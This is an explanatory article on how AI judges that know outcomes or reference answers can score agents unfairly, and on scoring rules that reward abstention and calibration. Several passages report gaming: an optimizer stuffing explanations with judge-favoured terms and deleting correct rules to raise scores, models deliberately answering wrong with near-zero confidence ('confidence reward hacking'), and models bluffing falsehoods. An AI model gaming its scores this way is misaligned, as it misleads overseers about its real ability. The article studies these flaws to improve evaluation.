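# AI judges that know the outcome or the reference answer

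## What a better-informed judge is, and when its knowledge makes it unfair

An AI judge is anything that scores the output of an AI system. Some judges are short programs that compare an answer with an answer key. Others are language models prompted to act as examiners, or reward models, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as language models that return a single score for a response instead of text. The system being judged is the agent. It may be a chatbot solving a maths problem, or a program that spends an hour searching the web and editing files. A longer run like this produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

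The agent gets a task and produces an output, the judge scores the output, and the developer uses the score. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of language-model judges, lists the main uses as comparing models, curating synthetic data and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, called the policy in this setting, by making it more likely to repeat outputs that scored above its average and less likely to repeat those that scored below. A mistaken score in a ranking misleads whoever reads the ranking, but a mistaken score in training also affects the agent itself, which changes until it produces what the judge scores highly.

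Judges often have privileged information, meaning information the agent could not see when it acted. Developers supply it on purpose, because checking a proof is easier with a correct proof to compare it to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, found that reference answers made all six of the language-model judges they tested more accurate on ordinary samples. A judge becomes unfair when it uses privileged information to mark down a step that was sound given the evidence, meaning reasonable on the information the agent had at the time, regardless of what happened later.

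### Four things a judge may know

The most familiar kind of privileged information is the final result, such as whether the tests passed, the customer got the refund, or the forecast came true. An outcome-informed judge is given this result when it scores the reasoning that led to it. It can then score good reasoning too low because bad luck spoiled the result, or score bad reasoning too high because the result was good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists a bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks a logical error because the final answer is correct.

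A judge may also hold a reference answer, a solution that it takes as correct and that the agent never sees. The judge can easily come to expect every right answer to resemble the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from contract review in which the agent and the human reference both flagged a revenue-target clause as invalid. The agent's reason was that a contractor does not control revenue, while the reason in the reference was that the document was the wrong type of contract for such a clause. The judge failed the agent because the agent's answer lacked a set phrase from the reference.

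A judge may also know the later parts of the trajectory. Suppose a coding agent opens the file named in an error message, finds nothing wrong there, and then finds the fault in a second file. A judge that sees the whole run can call the first step a detour, even though the first file was the obvious place to look at the time. This can happen even in a run that succeeds, so hiding the final result from the judge would not prevent it.

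Finally, a judge may know hidden facts about the environment, and this knowledge does not by itself make it unfair. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how agents handle private information in conversation with one another. Its judge receives a summary of what every agent knows, a table of who owns each item and how sensitive it is, and a transcript that notes who could see each message. The judge needs this information because it cannot spot a leaked secret without knowing that the item was secret. The table also records what each agent did *not* know, which helps the judge assess that agent's choices fairly. Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of the decisions accurate.

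The harm done by a judge's extra knowledge can be measured most cleanly by keeping the judge fixed and changing only what it sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reviews earlier work on AI evaluation and finds no design that does this across several datasets and measuring instruments. Psychologists have run versions of this experiment on people since the 1970s.

### The human experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Readers who were told no outcome gave a British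 victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and in every one, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

This is hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result more predictable once you know it. Knowing the result also changed which facts readers considered relevant. One sentence in the Gurka passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version of the experiment, readers who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while readers who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

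Two follow-up experiments come closer to a judge's job. In both, Fischhoff told readers the outcome. He asked those in the first to answer as if they did not know it, and those in the second to guess the answers of students who had not known it. The inflation was 9.2 points in the first and 8.7 in the second, neither significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so telling readers to ignore the outcome did very little. The size of these effects should be treated with some caution, because FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat with 890 participants and two failed ones.

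Outcome bias is a different error, in which a judge rates the same decision, made with the same information and the same probabilities, differently depending on its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by telling the raters the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave it 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Eight of the students were asked afterwards whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, although their ratings had shown the bias.

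A result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decider knew. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by telling the students that they had all the relevant information. In another experiment they ruled it out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and the bias appeared again.

Baron and Hershey's last experiment matters most for training, because the bias reversed the correct ranking. Each of 111 students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half of it red, or from a mystery deck of unknown composition. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which was evidence that the mystery deck was mostly black, and a mistake after a red card,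 which was evidence that it was mostly red. But of the students who read that the classmate had won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of those who read that the classmate had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 participants and found the effect again.

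The third error is the curse of knowledge, a failure to set aside one's own knowledge when judging what a less informed party could know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave it a formula. They first had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from an investment report. Later participants saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing what the first group had predicted on average. The right strategy was to ignore the actual figure. Their guesses tended instead to land between the first group's prediction and the truth:

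guess = *w* × (forecast with the extra information) + (1 − *w*) × (forecast without it)

At *w* = 0 the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely. At *w* = 1 they assume that everyone shares it. Payment for accuracy did not remove the error, and feedback after each guess did not reduce it. Trading in an experimental market cut it by about half. Camerer and colleagues drew the consequence for employers who judge staff by results: they will punish people too heavily for bad outcomes of good decisions. (Li and colleagues borrow the phrase for something looser, any bias that reference answers, rubrics or background material bring into a language model's verdict.)

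There is reason to expect that language models make these errors too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication of a study on hindsight and legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger effects than people did.

### Left, right or ask

A small example shows how such errors affect training. An agent at a fork must go left or right. It doesn't know which way is correct, only that left is correct with probability 0.7. The correct way earns a reward of 1 and the wrong way earns 0. The agent can guess, or it can first ask which way is correct and then go that way, which reduces the reward by 0.1. To maximize its expected reward, the agent should ask, because asking always yields 0.9, while the best guess yields 0.7 on average.

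Three judges could score the agent. The first rewards the final result. The second grades the first step against what someone who knew the fact would have done. The third, an information-matched judge, scores each decision only on the evidence the agent had when it made that decision.

| Judge | Go left | Go right | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the final result | 0.7 on average (1 or 0 in any one run) | 0.3 on average (1 or 0) | 0.9 every time |
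| Marks the first step against the informed choice | 0.7 on average (1 or 0) | 0.3 on average (1 or 0) | 0 every time |
| Information-matched | 0.7 every time | 0.3 every time | 0.9 every time |

The judge of final results ranks the three choices correctly, even though it gives zero to 30% of the "left" choices and left is always the better of the two guesses. Suppose the agent starts out choosing each option a third of the time. Its average score is then about 0.63, so training makes it more likely to ask (average score 0.9) and slightly more likely to go left (0.7). As the agent asks more often, its average score rises above 0.7. From then on, training makes going left less likely as well as going right, and the agent ends up asking.

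Under the judge that marks the first step, asking always scores zero, because someone who already knows the way would not ask. The agent therefore learns to go left every time, and earns 0.7 when it could have earned 0.9. A developer who watches the marks will see nothing wrong, since 0.7 is the highest average this judge gives. Reducing the penalty for asking, even to zero, would not help, because someone who knows the way would still walk on without asking.

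(The result does depend on the first step's mark being the thing that trains the first step. If the judge also marked the second step and added the two marks, a run that asked would collect 0 + 1 and come out ahead, but so would other runs that simply had more steps to score. If it averaged the marks, asking would get 0.5 and lose again.)

Researchers who train agents to copy an expert have long known this trap as the tiger problem. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen before it opens one. In the version that *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) analyses, the expert knows where the tiger is and so never listens, and a student that learns only from the expert cannot learn to listen. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explains that because the student cannot see what the expert sees, the expert appears to open doors at random,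 and the student does the same.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proves that a student imitating a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student cannot see. In its example with ten doors, the teacher opens the door with a reward of 2, while the student guesses among nine doors and averages a reward of about −1.6. At the fork, such an imitator would go left 70% of the time and right 30%. Its average reward would be 0.58, worse than if it always went left.

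*IGDrivSim* (2024) used a maze to test whether a student fails because it sees too little or because its teacher sees more. The imitator quickly learned the best policy when it and the expert both saw the whole maze, and also when both saw only part of it. Training failed when only the expert saw the whole maze, because the expert never needed to explore. This is good evidence for giving student and teacher the same information, though a maze is very different from a language model with a web browser.

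### Noise and bias

The judge of final results and the judge of first steps both use a fact that the agent lacked, but only one of them ruins the agent, because their errors average out differently over many runs. A judge's error is the score it gives an action minus the action's average value given the agent's evidence. If this error averages to zero for every action, the privileged information has only added noise. A nonzero average error is no worse if it is the same for every action, since the actions keep their order. If the average error differs between actions, the judge is biased, and a large enough bias reverses their order.

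At the fork, the judge of final results scores a "left" choice 0.3 too high in 70% of runs and 0.7 too low in the other 30%, so its errors average exactly zero. The judge of first steps scores asking 0.9 too low in every run. More data therefore makes the first judge's ranking more reliable, but makes the second judge more certain to rank the choices wrongly.

Noise still matters to anyone who draws a conclusion from one run or trains on a handful. If the agent guesses left in one run and asks in another, the judge of final results scores the guess higher 70% of the time, because a lucky guess scores 1 and asking scores 0.9. Over ten runs of each, guessing comes out ahead only if all ten guesses are right, which has a probability of about 3%. The noise cancels only if the runs cover different cases. If a training set contains one fork where left is correct, and the agent meets it a thousand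 times, guessing left scores 1 every time.

Whether the curse of knowledge makes a judge unfair depends on what the judge has to report. Suppose a judge tries to adopt the agent's point of view but falls short by some fraction *w*. It then assumes the agent gave "left" a probability of 0.7 + 0.3*w* when the fact is "left", and 0.7 − 0.7*w* when the fact is "right". If the judge reports the value of going left as a number, these errors cancel out to an average of 0.7 for any *w*, and asking, at 0.9, still scores higher. If the judge instead has to pass or fail the agent on whether it took the best step, it passes asking only while asking looks better than guessing. At this fork, the curse does no harm until *w* exceeds two thirds. Then 0.7 + 0.3*w* exceeds 0.9, so asking fails whenever the fact is "left", which is 70% of the time. Going left passes in those same runs, so the agent learns to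 guess. When the fact is "right", asking still passes until 0.3 + 0.7*w* exceeds 0.9, at a *w* of about 0.86. Above that, asking fails in every run, and the verdicts are the same as those of the judge of first steps.

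## Grading answers against a reference solution

The simplest way to give a judge privileged information is to put the correct answer in its prompt. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) describes an early use of this method. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that language-model judges graded mathematics, reasoning and coding questions poorly. They had a language model write a sample answer to each question and showed it to the judge, which then agreed with human graders more often. They did not filter the sample answers, and many turned out to be wrong.

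Reference answers have since become a standard part of training. According to *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, learn mainly from rewards for matching a reference. DeepSeek used fixed rules to assign these rewards when it trained R1, while the developers of Seed1.5-Thinking used a model as the judge.

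### From prompt to reward

An ordinary reward model scores a response from the question and the response alone. A reference-guided judge has a third input:

score = *R*(question, reference answer, response)

The function *R* may be a program. One widely used program, Math-Verify, looks for the final answer in the response and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. Yan and colleagues tested it on 2,000 responses that human annotators had labelled, half of them correct. It judged 85.6% of the numerical answers accurately but only 55.0% of the multiple-choice answers, where tossing a coin would score 50%.

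A language-model judge handles loose phrasing better. Its prompt contains instructions, the question, the reference answer, the response, and the required verdict format. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the majority verdict from five attempts counts. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small models solely for this task, and they label each response Correct, Incorrect or Invalid. A few lines of code then extract the verdict from the judge's output and convert it into a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

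A request for advice or a summary has no single right answer, so judges of such tasks often compare two responses instead of passing or failing one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used references to guide these comparisons and then trained agents on the results. For each of 60,000 instructions, the agent wrote five responses. The judge compared all ten possible pairs, which gave each response an average score, and the best and the worst became a training pair. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusted the agent to reduce this loss:

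loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(best) / *p*₀(best) ) − log( *p*(worst) / *p*₀(worst) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the agent gives a response, and *p*₀ is the same probability before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the agent must stay to its starting point. The loss falls as the best response gains probability relative to the worst. The reference affects the loss only through the judge's choice of best and worst, so if a judge ranks a valid response last because it doesn't resemble the reference, training steers the agent away from that response.

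### What a reference buys

Yan and colleagues measured the value of the reference by having twelve Llama and Qwen language models judge the same 2,000 responses with and without it in the prompt. The number before the first B in a model's name is its total parameters in billions, except for Llama-4-Scout, where it is only the parameters in use at any one time.

| Judge | Accuracy without reference (%) | Accuracy with reference (%) | Change when the reference is removed (points) |
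|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10 | 81.10 | −19.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75 | 94.00 | −18.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.40 | 92.00 | −17.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 | −16.90 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 73.95 | 90.01 | −16.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.25 | 94.00 | −15.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.30 | 92.35 | −15.05 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.15 | 93.80 | −13.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.10 | 73.05 | −8.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.00 | 83.25 | −8.25 |
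| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.35 | 60.95 | −5.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.50 | 44.15 | +0.35 |

Yan and colleagues summarize the loss in accuracy as roughly 5 to 18%, though their figures range a little wider. Only Llama-3.2-1B didn't lose accuracy, but it scored below 50% either way and so could not do the job. Qwen3-4B with the reference did far better than Qwen3-235B without it, presumably because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem.

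Even with a reference, some responses are hard to judge. Yan and colleagues built a second set from 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. The best judges scored 87.9% on it, and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Since 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, a judge that marked every response wrong would score 70.9%.

Krumdick and colleagues looked at which questions the reference helps with. They collected 1,200 responses to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and had three analysts label each response. They then compared the judges' verdicts with those labels using Cohen's kappa:

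κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the judge agrees with the analysts no more than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. A human-written reference raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.67. The reference helped more on the questions the judge could not solve, so a stronger judge should gain less from it on the same questions.

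A judge's own answer is a poor reference when that answer is wrong. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had answered incorrectly. A small judge with good references can beat a large one that relies on its own answers. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 on single responses, against 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answers, but GPT-4o scored higher on pairs, 0.64 to 0.56.

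This experiment favours the reference in one respect, because the analysts could see the human-written solution when they labelled the responses. If it led them to reject a valid alternative, a judge that made the same mistake would have counted as accurate.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions for using the reference. Shi and colleagues tested 11 judges on five sets of response pairs that people had labelled, mostly with references written by GPT-4o. With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges chose the response that people preferred 72.3% of the time. Two earlier prompts that included a reference, but little guidance on how to use it, raised this to 74.0% and 74.8%. The rate was 79.1% with a prompt called RefEval, under which the judge checks facts against the reference and compares how closely each response matches it. It was 77.7% with RefMatch, under which the judge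 only chooses the response more similar to the reference. Some of RefEval's lead over the basic prompt comes from better wording, because a reworded prompt without a reference reached 73.7%.

Shi and colleagues then trained two models on their own verdicts. Each model first learned to imitate answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and then judged its own responses using those answers as references. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, Llama-3-8B scored 53.9 after imitation alone, 67.5 after training with a judge that had no reference, and 73.1 after training with RefEval. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.8, 65.1 and 70.0. Most of the improvement over imitation thus came from self-judging, and the reference added about five points.

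References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, also raised Llama-3-8B's scores, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The two tests are similar, so with gains this far apart, neither figure measures the benefit precisely. Both tests also use language models as judges, so any preference the training judge shares with the test judge would also raise the scores.

RefEval instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This could penalize a careful agent, because a correct warning would count against its response if the reference omitted it.

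### Correct answers in a different form

A judge that compares an answer with a reference can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently. Yan and colleagues found this among the most common errors on their benchmark. Judges failed responses that listed the right values in a different order from the reference or left a correct expression unsimplified.

But a judge should not accept every equivalent expression. Liu and colleagues point out that if the question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified one should fail. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, one of them should be enough. The judge therefore has to determine from the question which differences matter.

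Liu and colleagues trained their judge on such differences. They had DeepSeek-V3 write up to three equivalent forms of each reference answer, checked these with an algebra program, and added them to the training data. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. The largest version reached 90.8% overall but only 84.1% on mathematics, where GPT-4.1 managed 66.6%. (Their test set leaves out the cases that simpler judges had agreed on, so ordinary grading should go better than this.)

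In contract review, the trouble can lie in the formula that scores the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that had to quote the offending passage of a contract. A program compared each quotation with the passage that a human reviewer had marked:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

The program failed any answer with an overlap below 0.5. If the reviewer marked a provision of 60 different words and the agent quoted only the 25 that state the obligation, the overlap is 25/60, or about 0.42, and the agent fails even though it found the right clause. Agents in these tests did shorten long provisions this way, as human reviewers also do, and the program failed quotations that people considered correct.

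These errors are biased, because they lower the score of some correct answers and not others. Suppose an agent can solve a type of problem in two ways. The textbook method gives a correct answer 80% of the time, and a second method does so 90% of the time but gives the answer in an unfamiliar form. If the judge wrongly fails a fifth of the correct answers in that form, the second method's average score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, below the textbook method's 0.80. Training will then favour the less reliable method, however many problems the agent practises on.

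Yan and colleagues found signs that a judge's mistakes affect the model trained with it. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with five judges, and the judges that scored higher on the team's benchmark produced larger gains in mathematics. Weak judges could even make the model worse. The experiment doesn't isolate the harm from rejecting valid alternative answers, because a weak judge also accepts wrong ones.

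*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a more direct example, in which an optimizer, itself a language model, rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. One of the judges compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a preamble full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts. This is one person's field report on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

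Judges can also give a response undeserved credit for resembling the reference. Li and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of responses and had a language model rewrite the weaker one in each pair to share features of the reference. On the original pairs, seeing the reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in ranking the two responses from 69.2% to 74.0%. On the rewritten pairs, it lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the rewritten pairs fell further, from 64.3% to 59.8%, and the other four judges lost between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Most of the drop in accuracy between the original and rewritten pairs came from the rewriting itself, which misled the judges even when they had no reference.

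The effect looks larger in multi-step mathematics. Li and colleagues gave judges flawed solutions to Olympiad problems, together with the official solutions, and asked them to locate the error. They then altered each flawed solution to make its approach more like the official one. QwQ-32B failed to locate 47% of the errors it had previously found, compared with 11% when the solution was left unaltered. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 36% and 8%. Li and colleagues call this tendency solution fixation. Their definition also covers marking down valid solutions that take another route, but their experiment measured only missed errors.

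Of these experiments, this one is closest to grading proofs, where the judge must assess an argument rather than compare final answers. Yan et al. and Liu et al. both left proofs out of their benchmarks, so high accuracy on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a judge will recognize a valid proof that differs from the official one.

### Wrong references

Zheng and colleagues' sample answers became part of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. A sign error in the reference leads to an area of 0 and the conclusion that the three points lie on a line.

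Krumdick and colleagues tested how judges handle such references by editing correct solutions to reach a wrong answer in the same style. They used these for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with the correct human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. A random reference from another question gave 0.50, so irrelevant text did little harm. The judges mostly followed the wrong answer, so they marked many correct responses wrong. Occasionally a judge detected the mistake and overruled the reference.

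Who wrote the reference made little difference. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked gave 0.61, not significantly different from the 0.69 for human-written ones. A developer can therefore save effort by having a model write the references, as long as people check them.

An optimizer that learns from a wrong reference can remove knowledge the agent already had. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which a reviewer wrote that a contract broke the rules because it lacked required tax clauses. The software that turned reviewers' comments into reference labels looked for a particular phrase, didn't find it, and recorded the contract as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge scored this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

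### What the agent could have worked out

In mathematics, an agent that cannot see the reference can still work out the answer from the facts in the prompt. When a judge fails a wrong answer, the reference saves it the work of solving the problem. An information-matched judge that could solve the problem would give the same verdict. The judge becomes unfair only if it adds a requirement that isn't in the question, such as a particular method. Precision can also be a hidden requirement, because the agent has to guess how exact to be if the reference gives a rounded figure and the prompt doesn't specify the number of decimal places. Liu and colleagues removed numerical questions with unclear tolerances from their test set.

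Other answers depend on facts that are missing from the prompt. A conversation in the dataset of Krumdick and colleagues contains both kinds of question. The first question is how IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, treats short-term and low-value leases. An agent cannot deduce an accounting rule, so it has to know the rule already. The next question is how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts for 2023, given that it starts on 1 April 2023 and has payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. An agent that knows the rule can answer this with arithmetic. The total of $21,000 is spread over 24 months, nine of which fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875.

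IFRS 16 is a public document, so it is fair to test whether an agent that gives accounting advice knows it. But if the question were what a supplier charged the company last week, and the agent had no invoice and no way to look one up, the question would test knowledge the agent could not have had. The judge is given only the question, the reference and the response, none of which records what the agent could find out. A wrong answer therefore scores 0 whether the agent reasoned badly from complete information or made the best possible guess from incomplete information. Krumdick and colleagues report agreement for both kinds of question together, so one cannot tell from their figures whether judges treat the two kinds differently.

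If the agent must guess, scoring against the reference still ranks the guesses correctly on average, as the judge of final results did at the fork. An agent that instead reports that the information is missing never matches the reference, so it always scores 0 unless the answer key gives credit for abstaining. CompassVerifier's third label, Invalid, could in principle distinguish such a response from a wrong answer. But Liu and colleagues also apply it to responses that were cut off or repeated themselves and to questions with a wrong reference answer, and in their main results they count everything labeled Invalid, including refusals, as incorrect. A developer who turned the labels into rewards in the same way would give zero both to an agent that declined to guess and to one that guessed wrongly.

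## Answer keys that give no credit for "I don't know"

If an agent scores zero for a wrong answer and zero for admitting ignorance, guessing can't lower its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why language models keep stating plausible falsehoods even after training meant to stop them. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

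If an answer key gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, an agent whose best guess has a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even at a confidence of 0.01, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the agent believes about which answers the key will accept. Giving the agent a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing is still better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

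Training with an answer key that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes the agent guess more and abstain less, because its guesses score above its average and its abstentions score below it. If a wrong answer harms the user more than no answer, the key is biased, and adding more questions won't correct the bias. A request for clarification also gets no credit, even when asking first was the best choice.

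Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten popular benchmarks give credit for abstaining. Nine do not, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, where an agent's software patch either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, where a language-model judge scores responses from 1 to 10. Even so, its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains invented facts. Several of the ten benchmarks use language-model judges that sometimes accept wrong answers, which further increases the expected score from bluffing.

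Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and a benchmark score is not a training reward. The argument depends on the assumption that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which is reasonable. The rewards that developers use in training for matching a reference answer have the same flaw.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the answer key and change the points. The question states a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

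average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For an agent that is 60% confident, the best response depends on the threshold:

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

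(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Deducting marks for wrong answers makes abstaining the best policy for an agent that is unsure enough, without changing the information the judge has. Exams for people have long used this penalty, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Neither the question nor the answer key determines *t*, so somebody has to choose it. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary or random threshold will do, as long as the question states it. A single agent can then do best at every threshold by adjusting to the one stated. If the threshold is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious to make the agent.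 An agent that learned caution under a hidden threshold of 0.9 would say "I don't know" when it was 60% confident, even to a user who would have wanted its guess.

Kalai and colleagues also want these thresholds in the main benchmarks, not just in special tests for hallucination, because a developer who gains on a special test may lose more on the widely read ones. They only propose this and did not train a model with it.

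### Scoring a stated probability

The other remedy asks the agent for an answer and a confidence *q*, the probability it gives to being right. The judge marks the result as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the agent loses (*q* − result)², a penalty known as the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the loss is smallest when *q* = *p*. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. An agent with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it states 0.6, and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

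Used alone, the Brier score has an awkward loophole. An agent can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and lose nothing at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding back the point for a correct answer:

reward = result − (*q* − result)²

If the agent states its confidence accurately, this score averages *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The agent therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's real chance of being right. At *p* = 0.6 it earns 0.36, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0 for the deliberate error.

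Adding a point for correctness doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Another common rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. With the point added, an agent with accurate 60% confidence scores about −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence near 0 scores about 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty also makes a deliberate error score better on any question where *p* is below one half. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They report that models learned to do it selectively on ordinary datasets when the reward allowed it. Damani and colleagues had tried such rewards without showing clear evidence of it.

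Tan and colleagues also show that the two remedies are closely related. If an agent with confidence *q* gets the same question under every threshold from 0 to 1, it answers when the threshold is below *q* and abstains otherwise, so stating *q* determines its score for the whole series. If each threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the total is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. The Brier version therefore combines all the thresholds and gives the low ones the most weight. Whoever uses the agent must still decide whether, for example, 60% confidence is enough to act on.

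### Calibration in training

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions where the agent often lacked the evidence needed to reach the reference answer. They started from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and mixed in irrelevant paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The judge still checked whether each answer exactly matched the reference.

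They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with the combined reward. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They then tested the same models on six other datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy (%) | Six other datasets: calibration error |
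|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming near certainty about every answer. The combined reward removed almost all of the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

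However, an error of 0.03 doesn't show that the model's confidence is useful for judging a particular answer. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% for every answer would have an error of zero, but users couldn't use its confidence to tell which answers were right. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined one, and stating 62.1% every time would have scored 0.24. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning the average, with a smaller part from distinguishing between questions. The model did learn to do this to some extent: given one right answer and one wrong one, it had higher confidence in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

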